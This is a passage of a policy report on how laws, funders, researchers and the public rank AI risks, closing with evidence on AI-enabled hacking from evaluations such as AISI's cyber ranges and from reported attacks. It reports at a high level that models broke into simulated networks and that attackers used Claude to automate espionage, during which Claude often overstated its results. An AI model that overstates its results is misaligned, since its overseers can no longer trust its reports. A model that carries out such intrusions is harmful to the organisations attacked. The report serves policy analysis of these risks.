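The oversight condition excludes a lot of hacking. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step as it breaks into a chain of hospitals, and 60 patients die. The toll is high enough, but the attack probably falls outside the definition because the criminal was supervising the model. If the criminal had given one instruction and left the model to work alone for a week, the same deaths would probably count.

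New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators first set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, then amended the law to follow California's definition closely. The remaining differences are mostly procedural. For example, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

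Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time as New York's. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits may improve how companies handle the risks the law covers, but they do not extend the law to other risks.

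The next table applies these texts to five cases. The conclusions are this report's interpretation, and no court has yet tested most of the wording. The last column also applies to Illinois where its definition matches California's.

| Case | June 2026 order | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal hacks hospitals with a model's help | Yes, if the model is a good enough hacker | Yes | Only if the model acts largely alone and the toll is high enough |
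| An extremist makes a nerve agent with a model's help | No | Yes | Yes, if the help is expert-level and the toll is high enough |
| An extremist plans a truck bombing with a chatbot | No | Only if the developer identifies the risk | No |
| A foreign state runs an AI influence campaign before an election | No | Yes, if it is large enough | No |
| Millions of people grow dependent on chatbots | No | Only if the developer identifies the risk | No |

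The truck bombing falls outside California's definition however high its toll, because the bomber is a person and the bomb is not a CBRN weapon. OpenAI's legal document also excludes it, but for a different reason. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already available elsewhere in a similar form, as many bomb-making instructions are. Dependence on chatbots falls outside the definition because its harms, however many people they affect, don't come from a single incident.

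States can deal with social harms in laws separate from those on frontier AI, so a count of frontier AI laws alone would leave these out. California, for example, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

### What 684 federal documents mention

A much larger count, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), covers 684 US federal documents from a public archive of AI laws and policies. They include laws, executive orders, agency guidance and bills that never passed. Each document's last major activity, such as being proposed or enacted, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

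A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, coded the documents using MIT's scheme of 24 kinds of risk. It gave a score of 1 for a risk the document did not mention and 2 for one mentioned briefly without specific measures. A score of 3, which Hung and colleagues call "good coverage", required clear measures against the risk, usually described in at least a paragraph.

Hung and colleagues then calculated two figures for each risk. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention the risk, and depth is the share of those mentions that have good coverage. For example, 130 documents mention the category that includes both disinformation and surveillance, so its breadth is 19% (130 of 684). Of those 130 documents, 50 have good coverage, so its depth is 38.5%.

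| Risk category | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12.0% | 24 | 29.3% |
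| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
| Loss of shared reality | 41 | 6.0% | 12 | 29.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Devaluing of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0.0% |

More documents mention disinformation (130) than cyber risks (112) if AI system security is excluded from cyber. Including it puts cyber ahead, with between 332 and 444 documents. The exact total is uncertain because one document can mention both AI system security and other cyber risks.

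The narrower count fits the dispute over testing better. AI system security covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing data from a chatbot or tampering with its training data. Governments test whether AI models can hack, and that risk belongs under cyberattacks. A hospital that buys an AI tool would want it to be secure even if no model could hack.

Hung and colleagues may also have swapped two headings in their appendix, where the description of cyberweapons appears under the heading for fraud and the description of fraud under the heading for cyberattacks. Slattery and colleagues number the two categories the other way round in the published scheme. If the headings are wrong, the figure for cyberattacks and weapons is 160 rather than 112, and cyber ranks above disinformation on both the broad and narrow counts.

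Even then, the lead would be modest, at 160 to 130. The first figure also includes weapons, not just cyberattacks, and the second includes surveillance as well as disinformation. The study is therefore weak evidence that federal documents neglected disinformation in favour of AI-enabled hacking.

It is better evidence that they neglected slow social harm. The last six rows of the table all describe harms that can build up without an attack. Their good-coverage figures add up to 60, but one document may appear in several rows, so at most 60 documents covered any of these harms in detail. That is under 9% of the total, and fewer than the 73 that covered AI system security alone in detail. One document has good coverage of power centralization, although experts put it among the five most severe risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

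The documents also mention national security more than any other sector. Hung and colleagues found it in 415 of the 684 documents, 282 of which discuss it in detail. Only 93 mention finance, although experts rated that sector extremely vulnerable to most of the 24 risks.

### How far to trust the federal counts

The coding is fairly rough. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that researchers chose a model by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* warns that the chosen model tends to find coverage that isn't there when a document uses governance language. The project also considers its coding of the governance failure category too unreliable to support conclusions. Such errors could easily account for the gap of 18 documents between cyberattacks and disinformation, but the gap between 332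 and 21 is much harder to explain that way.

Every document also counts equally, so a major executive order has the same weight as a short section of a flood-forecasting act that names AI as a possible research topic. A count of mentions therefore measures how often officials wrote about a risk, but it is weak evidence of how much power or money they committed to addressing it.

The cut-off date matters most for hacking. The documents end more than four months before the June order, so they don't include the classified benchmark or what followed from it. They also leave out state laws and any secret national security documents. A count of federal activity through the end of 2026 would probably show more attention to AI-enabled hacking, though one executive order would add only one document to the total.

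For terrorism and fraud, the more serious omission is general law. The archive includes documents that deal directly with AI but usually leaves out older laws that apply whatever tool an offender uses. American law already makes it a crime to support a terrorist organisation, to teach bomb-making in order to help someone commit violence, or to defraud people by phone or online. Even if those laws had been included, the study could not have counted terrorism separately, because MIT's scheme has no category for it.

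However, general laws do not make up for the lack of testing, because they mostly punish offenders and rarely require a developer to find out beforehand whether its model would help them. They often cover slow social harm less well, because there may be no offender to punish. Consumer, employment and privacy laws cover parts of it, but no general law makes it an offence to leave a population less able to tell true from false. Hung and colleagues suggest that coverage is weaker where harms are indirect or cumulative and nobody is clearly responsible for them.

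### A smaller check across 21 instruments

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) looks beyond US federal policy, scoring 21 prominent laws, voluntary standards, international declarations and company frameworks on 29 risks. An instrument scores 0 if it does not mention a risk, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it contains specific provisions on it, and 3 if it backs those provisions with enforcement.

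The average across all 609 combinations was 0.64. Security and conflict risks averaged 0.73, information risks 0.62, human and societal risks 0.35, and economic risks 0.30. This matches the pattern in the federal documents, where disinformation is close to cyberattacks and the slower social harms are far behind.

Company frameworks account for much of the security score. Franklin gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind 2.3 each for security and OpenAI 2.0. Excluding those three lowers the average from 0.73 to about 0.49 across the remaining 18 instruments. The average for those 18 on information risks would be that low only if the three companies averaged more than 1.4, which is unlikely because their frameworks contain little about persuasion. The other 18 instruments therefore probably cover information risks at least as well as security.

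Franklin alone chose the instruments, devised the categories and assigned the scores in April 2026, before the June order and several revisions of the company frameworks. Franklin published the reasoning behind each score, so others can challenge it, but a different choice of 21 instruments could change the averages considerably. On enforcement, only 2% of the scores reached 3 after Franklin grouped the 29 risks into eight categories. Almost all of those came from two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

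## Where money, research and public concern go

Funding is a useful second measure of attention, because a law can mention a risk that no one spends money on. Manifund, a platform through which donors support AI safety projects, tracks thirteen philanthropic funders, including itself. The figures in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because the funders also give to one another, and many of the entries are best guesses.

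Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. It mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

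### Which sums are comparable

The table gives Coefficient Giving's own figures for itself and Manifund's for everyone else.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | Over $1B | Commitments, some of which cover several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | An outside estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target that Longview has since taken off its website |
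| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit that includes causes other than AI |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | A plan, with over $60M in hand by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34M | $63M | Recommended grants from its main round |
| NVIDIA | None | $250M over five years | Computing power for British research, not cash |

The 2025 figures for Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are the easiest to compare, because both cover grants the funders had already decided on. The 2026 column also includes spending that is only hoped for. Even a firm commitment can overstate a year's spending. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million for the research group Epoch AI, but that money has to last three years.

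The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. In June the foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By 1 November it had not published a list of them.

Help in kind is harder to compare with cash grants. NVIDIA's contribution comes to $50 million a year if spread evenly, but researchers cannot pay salaries with it. The same is true of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its restricted Mythos model so that they can secure their software. This access helps defend against hacking, but adding its list price to a total of cash grants would overstate spending on that defence.

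Government research funds are small compared with private ones. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million that includes money from companies and foundations. In the United States, two federal research agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Neither programme addresses only one type of risk, since a model that reliably does what its developer intends is safer against most kinds of misuse.

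### What the largest funders want to prevent

Manifund sorts the money by donor, not by type of harm, so any split by risk has to be inferred from what the funders say they are looking for. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* lists bioweapon design and support for authoritarian control as examples of the extreme misuse it worries about. Its newest programme, which pays people to found AI safety organisations, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, classified the organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 and found that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Most of the fund's grants aim to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.

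Research on AI hacking is fairly well funded. The University of California, Berkeley, received $3.39 million in June 2025 for a benchmark of AI hacking ability, according to *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*, a list from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. Tech Against Terrorism paid for the first run of its terrorism benchmark itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists at least three projects on hacking or industrial control systems and at least two on biological threats. The AI Safety Fund, an industry fund, started in 2023 with about $10 million and seems to be winding down.

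A few funders support work on slow social harm. The OpenAI Foundation lists AI's effect on young people among its four resilience topics and is developing a separate programme on the economy. A German fund started by the investor Jan Beckers includes AI's "gradual effects on human development and social behavior" among the subjects it will pay for. Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years, but that money must also cover hacking, CBRN, loss of control and several other subjects.

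### How well the funding complaint holds up

Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, argued in July 2026 that a few funders devoted to catastrophic and existential risk dominate AI safety philanthropy. In his view, the budgets go to work on scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, while people are already using AI for fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation.

He is right that the money is concentrated and about what the biggest donors say they want, but less right about which catastrophes they pay to prevent. Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by September, on top of its AI grants. That work protects against bioterrorism as well as natural epidemics and hostile states, so anywhere from none to all of the money could count as counterterrorism spending. The other larger grants described here include nothing specifically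 for counterterrorism.

A bigger problem with the complaint is that AI safety tallies leave out the institutions that already deal with these crimes. A study group convened by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, put American counterterrorism spending at $175 billion in 2017. That is more than ninety times Manifund's total for 2026, although the figure is old and includes the cost of wars. Online platforms also spend heavily on removing extremist and abusive material. Mark Zuckerberg told US senators in January 2024 that Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent around $5 billion on it in the previous year.

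Hadley's complaint is therefore wrong if it means that society spends its money on runaway AI and neglects terrorism or child abuse, but a narrower version is right. Most of the older budgets for those problems pay for things like airport screening, police work and content moderation. They do not obviously pay anyone to find out what a new model will tell a would-be bomber, and AI safety funders have mostly not filled that gap.

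The older institutions may also be getting weaker. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that security experts had warned the House Intelligence Committee that counterterrorism expertise was fading and homeland defences were eroding. High past spending offers little reassurance if the people it paid for have left.

### What researchers put on the agenda

Research priorities look more balanced than the grants. In May 2026, AI developers, government institutes and academics met in Singapore to agree on which safety problems most need work. The result was the second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It lists research priorities by policy area, and the number in each area is a rough measure of how much attention each type of harm gets.

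| Policy area | Research priorities listed |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 5 |
| Mental health and consumer protection | 5 |
| Biological and chemical security | 4 |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | 4 |

Other areas include open-weight models, AI agents in the economy and loss of control. Mental health has five entries, as many as hacking, though the counts don't measure money or staff, and one entry may need far more work than another. One of the mental health entries is a call for real-world trials of how chatbots affect users, with a cautious, gradual release as in clinical trials.

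The entry on child safety is another reason to doubt that low research funding means neglect. Bengio and colleagues describe the science there as comparatively mature. Developers can already filter abuse material out of training data and detect it afterwards. The main obstacle is getting them to adopt common standards, and more research funding would do little to help with that.

Hadley objected that the field demotes present harms to a matter of "societal resilience", meaning preparing society to withstand failures and misuse. The Singapore document has instead given societal resilience more prominence. Its 2025 edition had three main parts, on assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth, on the grounds that growing numbers of incidents show prevention alone is not enough.

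### What the public worries about

The public ranks AI risks differently from grant-makers. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked 4,800 Americans in June 2024 to rate AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Respondents thought AI was less capable of causing existential catastrophe than immediate harm, and less likely to do so within ten years. They worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

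Experts seem to disagree with the public, since those in MIT's survey put weapons, cyberattacks and concentrated power near the top. Part of that gap comes from the questions, because the experts ranked risks by severity. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the public how significant each outcome would be if it happened, people rated existential and immediate risks about equally. The public and the experts may therefore differ less over how bad a catastrophe would be than over how seriously to take the chance of one.

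These ratings are a limited guide to opinion in late 2026. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the samples were balanced by gender and ideology but not random. The published results also group risks too broadly to show where hacking or terrorism would rank. The ratings predate recent events as well. ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of grave danger, soon after OpenAI disclosed that about 700 of its AI agents had hacked another company during a test. The analysts interviewed for it were split, and Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University called the "media hype" about existential risk disproportionate to its likelihood.

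In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when a message is about nearer harms, such as those to jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they are interested in which harms move people, and these may not be the ones that will do the most damage.

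### Whether one worry crowds out another

People who complain about funding often also claim that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from harms already happening. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* criticises. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a similar warning from a House of Lords committee in 2024, that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. But fear of catastrophe has not held back every near-term risk, since two years later an American executive order dealt almost entirely with cyberattacks.

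Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

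The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. By convention, researchers treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
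| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

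If reading about catastrophe distracted people from immediate harm, their ratings of that harm should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10. This result narrowly missed the conventional cut-off for statistical significance and did not recur in the third, larger experiment. The clearest effect on immediate harm was an increase in the first experiment, where reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm too.

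This is good evidence that a few headlines about one AI risk don't distract individual readers from others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, suggests treating claims of distraction as false in general. That seems too strong, because although a survey participant can worry about two things at once, a testing team that spends a month on hacking cannot spend the same month on extremism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

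Coefficient Giving's figures give limited evidence on whether AI displaces other causes within an institution. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, while its AI grants grew about as fast. It is also giving more to global health and farm animal welfare, so none of these causes shrank to make room for AI. But the figures don't show how fast the other causes would have grown without AI, and a donor with a growing budget can spend more on AI without cutting anything else. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as its main constraint, so one risk could still crowd out another for staff attention even when there is plenty of money.

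### Did fear of cyberattack hide al-Qaeda?

In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Sean Lawson (2026) argues that fear of technological catastrophe helped distract the United States from al-Qaeda in the late 1990s. Lawson has written a book on exaggerated warnings about cyberattack, and as a student in 1999 he catalogued chemical and biological terrorism for a research centre in California. He recalls a security establishment preoccupied with hackers and exotic weapons, even though the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to use anthrax and the widely predicted "electronic Pearl Harbor" had not happened. Lawson thinks officials imagined too many threats before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and could not decide which to prepare for, whereas the usual verdict is that they lacked imagination.

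Parts of the official record support him. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, found that several agencies had thought about aircraft as weapons. Aviation security officials described a "suicide hijacking operation" in 1999, though they judged it unlikely. The Commission also found that intelligence analysts had established methods for anticipating surprise attacks but did not regularly apply them to terrorism. The one important exception was al-Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A Commission staff statement published by the news site Scoop describes a 1998 presidential directive on counterterrorism that was partly meant to stress unconventional threats.

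That supports Lawson's argument about exotic weapons, but there is much less evidence for the part about hacking. According to the Commission, the government put too little effort into al-Qaeda, which had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 2001. The campaign to contain Serbia in the late 1990s was orders of magnitude larger than the effort against al-Qaeda. Military planners dropped an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, partly because it would distract from their main subject, war in Korea. The CIA's counterterrorism centre set up a branch for strategic assessment only in July 2001, and the branch's chief started work on 10 September. If another concern drew attention away from al-Qaeda, it is at least as likely to have been conventional war as cyberattack.

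Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism in the White House, testified that the Clinton administration had "enormously" increased the counterterrorism budget, according to a CNN transcript (2004). John Ashcroft, attorney general in the next administration, rejected an FBI appeal for more counterterrorism funds, according to the Center for American Progress' *Bookmarked 9/11 Commission Report*, a partisan digest that cites the relevant page of the Commission's report. Neither fact shows money moving from counterterrorism to newer concerns such as cyber defence.

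One detail in the Commission's chapter supports Lawson's worry better than his own version does. An official who led analysis at the counterterrorism centre until 1999 discounted warnings of catastrophic terrorism because he thought they were only about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He was still playing down even that danger in 2001, several months before the attacks. Associating mass killing with exotic weapons made it easier to overlook a group that might use ordinary ones. The safety frameworks that test for nerve agents but not truck bombs could lead to a similar mistake, though the harm would be much smaller.

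Lawson wrote partly in response to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). The review quotes an academic witness who compares the government's slowness on AI to its failure of imagination before 2001. The committee also recommends action on rare, extreme "Black Swan" risks from AI. But Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report* (2026) estimates that AI fills only about a tenth of the review's pages, and the committee gives separate sections to foreign terrorist groups, homegrown extremists, drones, cyberattacks and foreign influence.

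The review treats AI and ordinary terrorism separately. The House Intelligence Committee says adversaries use AI for sophisticated hacking, rapid propaganda and quick information gathering. Its section on homegrown extremists covers people who radicalise online and attack with guns, vehicles, knives or homemade bombs. That section lists social media and encrypted messaging among the places where they radicalise, but does not mention chatbots.

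## How much harm AI-enabled hacking does

An American executive order deals almost entirely with hacking, and three of the five company frameworks compared above set a threshold for it. Whether hacking deserves that much attention depends on what AI models can do in tests, what attackers have done with them and how much damage followed. Tests now provide strong evidence that models can hack, and evidence of real attacks grew quickly in autumn 2026. Evidence of damage is much weaker, because officials who warn about these attacks have mostly not given figures for the losses.

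### Mythos and the jump in exploitation

Breaking into a computer through its software requires finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in both skills. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill with exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations. The researchers were most worried by its ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

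Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model soon afterwards. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. The network had no defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

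Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. It is therefore fairly certain that there was a jump, but unclear how large it was. Some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they had looked at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

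Epoch AI was less sure about the claim that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and a search that large might have found many of the same flaws with an older model. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which still saves defenders and attackers a lot of work.

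### A test with no planted weakness

AISI then spent five months building a harder target, a simulated research company called Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended practices and, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed.

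The table shows how quickly results on AISI's simulated networks changed. The May results come from ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Cooling Tower is a simulation that includes industrial control systems.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
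| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the range took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI had already rated the model Critical for hacking. Under OpenAI's criteria, one way to reach that level is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results supported the rating.

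Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. These gaps may explain why the result looks better than one from September, when the testing firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems but could not break into fully hardened targets.

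AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget or a human partner might have improved the results. The NCSC said the findings did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

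AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that ordinary users face. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public versions, but a better guide to what one could do with open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a leading closed model from February on a set of 70 hacking tasks. The NCSC expects that during 2027 open models will reach the ability seen in Zero Energy. The forecast is based on their usual lag of four to six months behind closed models, and AISI has cautioned that its measurements of the lag do not show whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

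### What attackers have done with AI

The best-known early case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers, a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used Claude to automate about 30 attacks on companies and governments, and AI did as much as 80% to 90% of the work, according to The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again*. Only a few attacks succeeded, and Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results. The case is good evidence that a capable state group found AI worth using, but weaker evidence that AI let the group do something it could not have done with more staff.

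For much of 2026, attacks did not seem to keep pace with the test results. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates by September, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Nobody had seen a comparable rise in exploitation either when the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

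Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were using security-testing software in which AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them. They ran it on cheap open models or on closed models through illegally resold access. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses these tools exploited (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This may partly explain why the NCSC's message changed. The large number of newly discovered flaws had not led to a matching rise in attacks, but AI agents were finding old weaknesses that organisations had not fixed.

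Even a sharp rise in reported breaches would be hard to attribute to AI. A privacy regulator might receive 100 reports in one month and 800 in a later month of the same year, but its count would not show which breaches involved AI, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of the supplier's customers to file reports.

On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) says the campaigns began in October or earlier and that attackers had automated several stages of a break-in, from scouting a target to removing its data. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). CISA, the American cyber defence agency, had said the same week that it had responded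 to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

The FBI's main example is a free testing tool called Artex, which attackers were misusing within weeks of its release in July. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but that did little to stop its use because people already had copies. In one count of 8,427 exposed Artex control pages, 7,596 first appeared after that date. Some of the pages belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

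### The missing figures for damage

These warnings do not give enough information to estimate total losses or deaths. The FBI names no victims and does not say how many incidents occurred. The NCSC refers to organisations "across multiple sectors", and Martin's account of its statement gives no figure for money lost or people hurt. Neither warning, as reported, attributes a death to AI-enabled hacking, but deaths may still have occurred, since a hospital may take months to establish whether an attack contributed to a patient's death.

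Visible disruption is a poor measure of how much harm AI-enabled hacking does. In the weeks before the FBI's warning, widespread technology failures affected American services, including systems at the National Security Agency. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, according to Skinner, although the Agriculture Department reported a security incident.

Older attacks show how large the damage can be without AI. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, and American officials put the cost at about $10 billion, about ten times the property loss that counts as catastrophic under California's law. Deaths are rarer and harder to attribute. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and a hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result was one of several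 factors in a patient's death.

Even a complete list of attacks would not show how much of the harm AI caused. Suppose that criminals using AI agents break into 1,000 companies in a year, and that people with ordinary tools would have carried out similar attacks on 600 of them. AI then caused 400 additional break-ins, plus any extra damage its speed did in the other 600. Nobody can observe the 600 directly, so investigators would have to estimate it from earlier trends, which also change when more companies report attacks or ransom payments become more profitable.

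### How a break-in could become a catastrophe

Most break-ins harm one organisation, but an attack can cause far more damage when many organisations run the same software, because a single flaw exposes all of them. NotPetya spread this way. AI could make such attacks more common by helping attackers turn newly discovered flaws into working exploits faster. Epoch AI expects that if everyone had access to models like Mythos, companies would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

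Damage can also spread because services depend on one another. A hospital needs electricity, water, laboratory results and a way to pay suppliers, and a power company needs telephones and computer networks to restore supply. If several of these services fail together, each takes longer to repair. The US Energy Department is using AI to find weaknesses in the grid and model these dependencies, as Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports. Banks are a similar concern, since a failure at one can stop payments to others. RUSI, a British defence think tank, points to worries about Mythos among financial regulators.

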